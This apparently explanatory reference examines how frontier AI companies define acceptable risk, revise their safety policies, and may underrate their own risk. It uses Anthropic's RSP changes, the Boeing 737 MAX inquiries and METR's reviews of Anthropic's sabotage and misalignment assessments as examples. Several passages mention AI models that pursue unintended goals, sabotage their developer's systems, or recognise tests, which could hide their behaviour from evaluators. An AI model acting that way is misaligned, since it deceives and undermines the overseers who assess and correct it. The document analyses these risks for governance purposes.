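A company can keep information from the public and still share it with some outsiders. OpenAI gave selected third parties confidential details of the biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, and asked them for feedback. It could show a complete Safeguards Report to an independent reader in the same way, but under its framework, OpenAI decides whether to do so.

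## How much risk do AI companies accept, and can they change the answer?

None of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The companies mostly list AI abilities that call for stronger safeguards, then describe the result they want in words rather than numbers. They can also rewrite these standards, and Anthropic has done so shortly before one would have applied.

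### What "acceptable" means

Google has to reduce risk to "an acceptable level". OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which its Preparedness Framework defines as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That definition specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely it may be, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1% chance a year of causing such harm, or only one with a 0.001% chance.

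Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. People can disagree about what counts as strong or significant, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The company's assessments use similar language. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that has escaped notice. (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) It also describes catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm would put the remaining risk at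 2% (5% × 40%). Another who takes them to mean 1% and 70% would put it at 0.3%, about a seventh of the first estimate.

Some frameworks contain numbers, but these rarely measure harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, which measures ability. The plainest numerical acceptance criteria come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted test questions and to lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK.

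Outsiders can check figures like these, which is an advantage. But a 5% answer rate on forbidden questions measures only how well a safeguard works. The risk also depends on how many people try to get around it and what they could do with an answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a forbidden question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

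The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, criticises the frameworks because none of them states how much residual risk the developer tolerates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't give a figure either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

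### Five developers and one total

A company can also judge its model by marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. This can make every developer's share look small while the total is large.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers have equally capable models. Each release adds a 0.9% annual chance of one specified catastrophe, and each developer is willing to add up to 1%. All five releases pass, but nobody has set a limit for the total risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991⁵, or 4.4% a year, and about 36% over ten years.

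The gap can be wider if the models are substitutes. Suppose an attacker needs only one poorly guarded model, and the yearly risk is 4.4% with five such models on the market and 4.3% with four. Withdrawing any one model would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so all five developers can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 points. Those figures add up to 0.5 points, but withdrawing all five models would lower the risk by 4.4 points, so the other 3.9 points appear in no developer's assessment.

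Marginal reasoning is sound for a single developer that can't influence the others. If a rival has already released the same dangerous ability without safeguards, holding back a second model protects few people and denies its benefits to many. The reasoning breaks down when every developer uses it, because each treats the others' releases as something it can't change. It also lets the baseline rise gradually, since each release becomes part of the baseline and makes the risk added by the next one look small.

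Google's framework lets the company take into account that similarly capable models are already available with few mitigations. Under OpenAI's more detailed clause, the company may lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

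Those conditions prevent OpenAI from making an adjustment without disclosing it. But staying more careful than the least careful developer requires little if that developer has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the extra risk is meaningful.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example, Anthropic would have to mention the 4.4% but could still release the model.

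### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gives the fullest explanation of why a company that thinks the total risk is too high would carry on. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or use its position for the public's benefit. The world may then be more dangerous, even though that company's own models are safer. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

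In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic gave three further reasons why it couldn't hold to its old standard alone:

- The evidence is ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials haven't settled the matter, partly because stronger models are out by the time they finish. Uncertain evidence makes a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.
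- Governments have moved slowly, and American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards may be beyond any one company. RAND, an American research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and expects it to need help from national security agencies.

Google made a shorter version of the argument in February 2025, when it wrote in its framework that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

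Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match that model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't.

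The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. It is less convincing for a model that might sabotage its own developer's systems, because such a model is a separate source of accidents and becomes no safer when a rival has one too. The five risks then add up, as in the 0.9% example, and a company that fixes its own model removes its whole share of the total.

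The argument also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own history. The company credits its first policy, in 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top" and considers it very strong. If so, a company that relaxes a standard may lead others to relax theirs. Amodei also acknowledges that a company leading the field accelerates it, so the argument has to include that downside of Anthropic staying at the frontier.

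### Standards that moved as they came due

Anthropic's earlier policies tied each capability threshold to a numbered set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 included protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's restrictions.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

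Anthropic called the revision minor and published it. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had disagreed about the original target. Some believed that the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the easier target about a week before Anthropic had to meet it. The bus company that moved its limit for high risk from 9 to 10 would have been doing much the same.

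Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must Anthropic show? | That its safeguards keep risk acceptable | What the risk is, and whether the benefits justify it |
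| What if the safeguards aren't ready? | Hold back the model, or reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels | Delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors |
| Must it protect weights from state-level thieves? | Yes, at the highest thresholds | No, but it recommends this for the whole industry |
| Does it publish an overall risk assessment? | Not as a regular duty | Yes, every three to six months |

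This change also came close to a deadline. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risk of misalignment to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, a judgement it admitted was partly subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

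Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the higher threshold as well, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required, at minimum, security against state-level thieves. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious research into such security but doesn't have to achieve it first. It also has to keep central records of its AI development, run systematic alignment assessments and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. Anthropic dropped the old requirement less than nine months before the question arose, though nobody can be sure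 that it would have applied in November, because the company has redefined the threshold since 2025.

A revision in May 2026 made the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons stricter. It now covers damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas in February it covered damage "far beyond" that of the pandemic. The same revision also set a demanding capability test, under which the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

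Anthropic can change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. No outside body has to agree, and there is no waiting period for objections. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last, version 3.4, was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

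### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause, but a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and create agreement about the risks.

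By those standards, Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly worked. It got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, a hard but achievable target, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the capabilities relevant to the next level, ASL-4, within two years, but he sees no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope that models didn't reach those capabilities so soon.

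He also writes that the old policy put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the business, the people who measure the model have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't.

This is an unusually frank account, from inside a company, of the weakness in self-grading. A strict limit does little good if the company bound by it also measures whether it has been reached. Anthropic relieved the pressure by loosening the consequence of reaching the limit. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone else do the measuring, although that would not have made the security targets easier to meet.

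Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone to warn others might one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time. He prefers to judge each measure by how much risk it removes relative to how much it hurts the business, because burdensome rules with modest benefits lead to resentment and box-ticking. That is a reasonable way to choose between safeguards, but it doesn't establish how much risk is too much.

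### GovAI's analysis and the charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund examined the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which by its own reasoning would leave it behind. It could keep the commitment and use an escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer.

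They still see drawbacks. A pause is a signal that governments and the public can't easily miss, and a report in which a company admits high risk but defends a release won't have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". They suggest that it could at least have required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

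The escape clause matters to the dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to allow the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. On this reading, the commitment to pause had always been conditional.

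Others read the policy as a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointed to the policy's wording. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replies that he had said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

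Both sides agree on more than the tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also prefers an open retreat to a quiet one. His sharpest point is that the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross a line, whereas the 2024 clause let it relax its safeguards after a rival had crossed one or was about to.

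That point is hard to answer. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, so it didn't technically violate it. But it's hard for outsiders to plan around a commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome, and Anthropic's employees had encouraged people to plan around this one.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training. Since April, the policy has made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

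The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Less than a week after the announcement, nobody can tell whether this pause will meet those conditions. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can decide when to end it.

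### Fixing the number first

Before testing a model, a company could instead decide how much risk it will tolerate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose setting such a limit, called a risk threshold, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a company might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Companies would use the risk threshold to set their capability thresholds, which they would still mainly rely on for everyday decisions.

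Campos and colleagues, who work with the French non-profit SaferAI, link risk tolerance to safeguards by pairing measures of danger with measures of control. A company can use these pairs to calculate how strong its controls must be at each level of danger to stay within its tolerance.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. This limit is separate from its limits for individual workers and neighbours. The figure can serve as an illustrative starting point for AI, although an AI model differs from a chemical plant.

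Suppose a developer adopts that limit for attacks that kill at least 50 people and would not have succeeded without its model. It estimates that two groups a year would seriously try such an attack with the model's help, and that without safeguards, this help would give each group a 1% chance of success. That makes 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. To reduce that to one every 5,000 years, the safeguards have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

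If the next model is better at biology, it will need stronger safeguards. The last column uses 95% confidence, as in the testing example at the start of this reference, and assumes that the trials resemble real attacks.

| Chance of success per attempt, without safeguards | Attacks without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop | Trials in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One in 50 years | 99% | 299 |
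| 5% | One in 10 years | 99.8% | 1,497 |
| 10% | One in 5 years | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The developer now knows, before it trains the next model, roughly how well its safeguards will have to work. If the table requires them to stop 99.8% of attacks and they stop only 99%, the model fails, regardless of how anyone interprets "acceptable".

A numerical limit can also be divided among the five developers. If society will tolerate at most one event in 5,000 years from all of them together, each gets a fifth of that, or one in 25,000 years. Even the weakest model in the table then needs safeguards that stop 99.8% of attacks. No developer can cite the others to justify exceeding its share, though somebody has to set the shares. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

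The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities yet. The table's figures of two groups a year and a 1% chance of success are invented, and real ones would be little better than informed guesses because there is no record of AI-assisted mass killings to count from. If 20 groups a year tried instead of two, the safeguards in the first row would have to stop 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%. Anthropic's trouble with biological risk shows how slow it is to gather better evidence. A company that wants to release its model could also choose whichever guess lets it pass, and the decimal places would make the result look more scientific than it is.

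Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, so they don't yet want companies to base major decisions directly on risk estimates. But the objection applies to estimating the risk. A company can state how much risk it will tolerate, which is a value judgement, without estimating anything.

An assessor who calls a risk "low" without giving numbers is still guessing how many people will try to cause harm and how often they'll succeed. If the assessor writes down "between one and 20 groups a year", someone who knows more about terrorism can check the estimate. If the safeguards are good enough for one group but not for 20, the developer should next study how many groups are likely to try, and a cautious developer would plan for 20 in the meantime.

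Numbers would also make it easier to see when a developer changes its standard. If a developer moved its limit from one attack in 5,000 years to one in 500, everyone could see that it had decided to tolerate ten times the risk. After Anthropic's rewrite in February, informed people couldn't agree on how much had changed.

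## Why might a developer rate its own risk too low?

A developer may rate its own risk too low because declaring high residual risk immediately leads to delay, extra work or a refusal, while underrating it has consequences for the developer only if somebody finds out.

### The price of an honest grade

Call the cost of declaring high residual risk D, the penalty for underrating it F, and the chance of getting caught p. A company that cares only about money gains by underrating its risk whenever:

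p × F < D

Suppose, for illustration, that a company gains €1 million (D) by underrating a risk and faces a €10 million penalty (F) if caught. Underrating is then profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught (p) is below 10%. At 2%, the expected penalty is €200,000, so the company gains €800,000 on average. At 25%, the expected penalty is €2.5 million, so it loses €1.5 million on average.

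| Cost of declaring high risk (D) | Penalty if caught (F) | Underrating pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €10 million | 10% |
| €200,000 | €10 million | 2% |
| €3 million | €10 million | 30% |
| €1 million | €2 million | 50% |
| €1 million | €100 million | 1% |

D can include more than the delay to one project. The Polish managers whom Osiej and Czarnecki describe also feared for their existing business.

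The chance of getting caught is usually smaller than the chance of an inspection, because the inspector also has to show that the grade was unreasonable. If an authority reopens one assessment in 20 and proves its case half the time, p is 2.5%. With D at €1 million, the penalty would have to exceed €40 million for underrating to lose money on average.

Nobody has measured p for risk grades. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that about a third of securities frauds at large American companies are detected. At that rate, underrating would benefit the developer only if F were less than three times D. But p is probably lower for risk grades, because a fraud usually leaves false entries in the accounts, while an optimistic grade may be impossible to prove wrong.

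The calculation also treats the company as one person, but a manager may earn a bonus for launching on time and move to another job before the penalty arrives.

### Honest ways to get the wrong grade

So far we have assumed that the company knows its true risk and hides it. But an assessor can also underrate risk in good faith, and bigger fines do little to deter such mistakes because the assessor doesn't know they are making them.

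One cause is motivated reasoning, the tendency to find the convenient conclusion more convincing. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same file on a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both had to predict what a real judge had awarded. When the students learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher on average than the defendants'. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, so most of the students were probably not lying. A product team likewise knows which side it is on before it reads its test results.

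Assessors can also mislead themselves by choosing which tests to run and when to stop. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. An analyst who followed a fixed plan would have found a false effect 5% of the time. The rate rose to 61% when the analyst could choose between outcomes, add participants after a first look, drop a condition and adjust for gender.

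A developer may rate its own risk too low if it can repeat a safety test and report the first pass. Suppose a safeguard fails one time in ten, and passing the test requires ten trials without a failure. The safeguard will pass 35% of the time if the team runs the test once, but 72% of the time if the team can run it up to three times. The team may have a reasonable excuse for each repeat, such as a bug in the test software.

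Weak elicitation, where testers put too little effort into drawing out what an AI model can do, is harder to spot. In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, and the top score on one type of software flaw was 0.05 out of 1. Two months later, Google's Project Zero reported in *Project Naptime* that it had reached 1.00 by giving models better tools, such as a debugger, and several attempts. Meta had no obvious reason to want a low score, but a developer that did could get one by stopping early, and the result would look like that of a weak model.

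The fourth cause is that reviewers may tell their boss what the boss wants to hear. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, Tetlock (1983) told people they would have to justify to a stranger their opinions on matters such as capital punishment. People who knew the stranger's politics shifted their stated opinions toward the stranger's views, while those who didn't know thought about the question in a more complex way. A safety reviewer whose manager has already announced a launch date knows the manager hopes for a low risk rating, and may shift toward it.

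Higher penalties or more inspections may deter developers from deliberately understating risk. Setting the tests and the pass mark in advance, or having someone with no stake in the launch do the grading, helps more when the bias is unintentional.

### How Boeing graded the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Inquiries documented in unusual detail how Boeing misjudged its own safety system.

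The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

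Aircraft makers classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how strong the manufacturer's evidence of safety has to be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Boeing was counting pilots as a safeguard, because it assumed they would recognise the problem and correct it promptly.

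Boeing took that assumption from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and checked it in a simulator, but the check was too easy. Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would, without simulating the failed sensor. On the accident flights, the bad sensor also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to sort out several problems at once instead of the single one Boeing's test pilots faced.

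Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption in federal guidelines that a pilot responds within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the session, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

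In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots then re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and Boeing left its hazard classification unchanged, but the House committee found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse the effects of single or multiple failures. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the simulator flights without working through the effects of a failed sensor.

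The FAA was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, where some of the company's own employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf. According to *Delegated to Boeing*, a press account reposted on a pilots' forum, FAA engineers first kept the assessments they considered most critical. Managers then pressed them to work faster because the MAX was nine months behind its Airbus rival. The FAA was presumably less likely to keep the assessment of a system with a modest hazard class, so Boeing's grade may also have reduced how closely the FAA checked that grade.

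The minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting come closest to evidence of deliberate understatement. They record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

The authorised representatives were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one representative raised the concern that a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Colleagues discounted it, and the representative didn't pass it on to the FAA. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing later rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule. He told the committee that when he approved the more powerful MCAS,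 he didn't know it relied on a single sensor.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed "regulatory capture" as well as Boeing. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more restrained but reached a similar view of the delegation. It concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash, and that the system did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

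An earlier report by the inspector general found that Boeing had not given certification documents to the FAA on the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but the agency's certification engineers told the inspector general they had not known.

Some of this was deception. In a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. Other employees seem to have believed what they wrote. One replied "I don't think this is safety" when asked in 2016 whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue.

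The sums involved also suggest that financial calculation alone can't explain why Boeing rated the risk too low. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. On Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft, that made D at least $150 million. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crisis, F, at more than $18 billion. At those figures, underrating the risk would have paid only if the chance of disaster was below about 0.8%. Even if D were ten times as large, the break-even chance would be only about 8%. Boeing's managers probably never expected to pay F, because they didn't think the aircraft would crash.

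The pressure on the tests continued after the penalty. During the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

One disaster can't show how often delegated assessments go wrong. Investigators examined this case so closely because two aircraft had crashed, and the inspector general also noted that the FAA's safety record had historically been excellent.

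### What AI company staff describe

A frontier AI company can lose a great deal by delaying a release, because it competes to release models early and needs investors to fund the next one. In a 2023 investor pitch obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic wrote that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that believes this will consider even a short pause very damaging.

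In 2024, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

Several employees who resigned in 2026 described similar pressure. Mrinank Sharma wrote in a letter on leaving Anthropic in February that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026). Sharma was writing about himself, the organisation and society at large, so the remark is weak evidence about any particular assessment.

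Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

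Anthropic's leaders hardly disputed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though he also thought Anthropic was trying its best. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These comments concern the direction of the whole industry, so they don't show that Anthropic had underrated the residual risk of a model it had already released.

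David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and called that culture "broken" in an interview for Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach Robinson thinks no longer works for more capable AI. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

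OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

In these accounts, neither Coxon nor Robinson accuses colleagues of falsifying a grade. Robinson calls them smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. That sounds more like unintentional bias under a tight schedule than deliberate understatement of risk. But people who resign publicly are not typical employees, and those who stay may own shares whose value depends on the next launch.

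In the same week as Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. This is also evidence against Robinson's picture, because the tests could evidently produce an inconvenient result and the company acted on it.

### Reasons to rate risk higher

The threat of lawsuits should make a developer more cautious, since the damages it could owe grow with the harm, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an AI-assisted attack caused €200 billion of damage and the developer had €20 billion, it would lose at most a tenth of what the attack cost other people. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Reputational damage has a similar limit, because at worst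 it puts the company out of business.

Whistleblowers make an understated grade more likely to be exposed. If each of 200 employees who see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing one, the chance that at least one employee would do so would be 18%, enough that underrating would lose money on average in the €1 million example. With only 50 readers, the chance would be 5%, and underrating would be profitable again. But whistleblowers can only expose problems they have noticed, so they offer little protection against optimism that the whole team shares.

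A developer may even gain from calling its model dangerous, because doing so advertises the model's capability. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released it that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In the illustrative example, if the publicity is worth €400,000 to the company, the net cost of declaring high risk falls from €1 million to €600,000, and the break-even chance of getting caught drops from 10% to 6%. If the publicity is worth more than €1 million, the company gains by exaggerating the risk.

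Publicity mostly rewards developers for reporting high inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. A developer can boast that its model is extremely powerful and that its safeguards control the danger, which overstates the inherent risk while still understating the residual risk.

### When companies assume the worst

Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards because they can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for this reason, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company seeking the lowest possible risk rating would have treated these models as below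 the threshold.

Even a company that cared only about money might have made these two cautious decisions, though, because they cost fairly little. Both companies had prepared the stronger safeguards in advance and launched the product on the day they announced the designation, so D was small. Anthropic had also narrowed its security target eight days earlier.

A precautionary designation also covers only how dangerous the model might be without safeguards, and the developer still grades the safeguards itself. The bus company could admit that its cameras were high-risk and then rate its managers' review 90% effective.

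Decisions to give up a launch or a training run are better evidence than convenient decisions that developers don't underrate their own risk. OpenAI made this kind of sacrifice with its partial pause over GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's partly subjective finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold was convenient for the company, though it may well have been correct.

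A fairer test would compare all the borderline models, including those that a company decided needed only ordinary safeguards. If developers gave borderline models the higher risk rating mainly when stronger safeguards were ready, that would suggest that cost was influencing the rating. Companies announce which models they decide need stronger safeguards, but they have less reason to publicise the borderline models they decide don't.

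## What did outsiders find when they checked AI companies' risk assessments?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments of its own models. METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but in two reviews it found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish this.

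| Published | Risk under review | What METR saw | Did METR agree that the risk was low? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, internal documents and one employee interview | Yes | Anthropic was too sure that its models hadn't recognised its tests |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | The tests might miss bad behaviour, and little evidence showed what the model couldn't do |
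| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report and a confidential supplement | Yes | The evidence did not establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to mid-July | The internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
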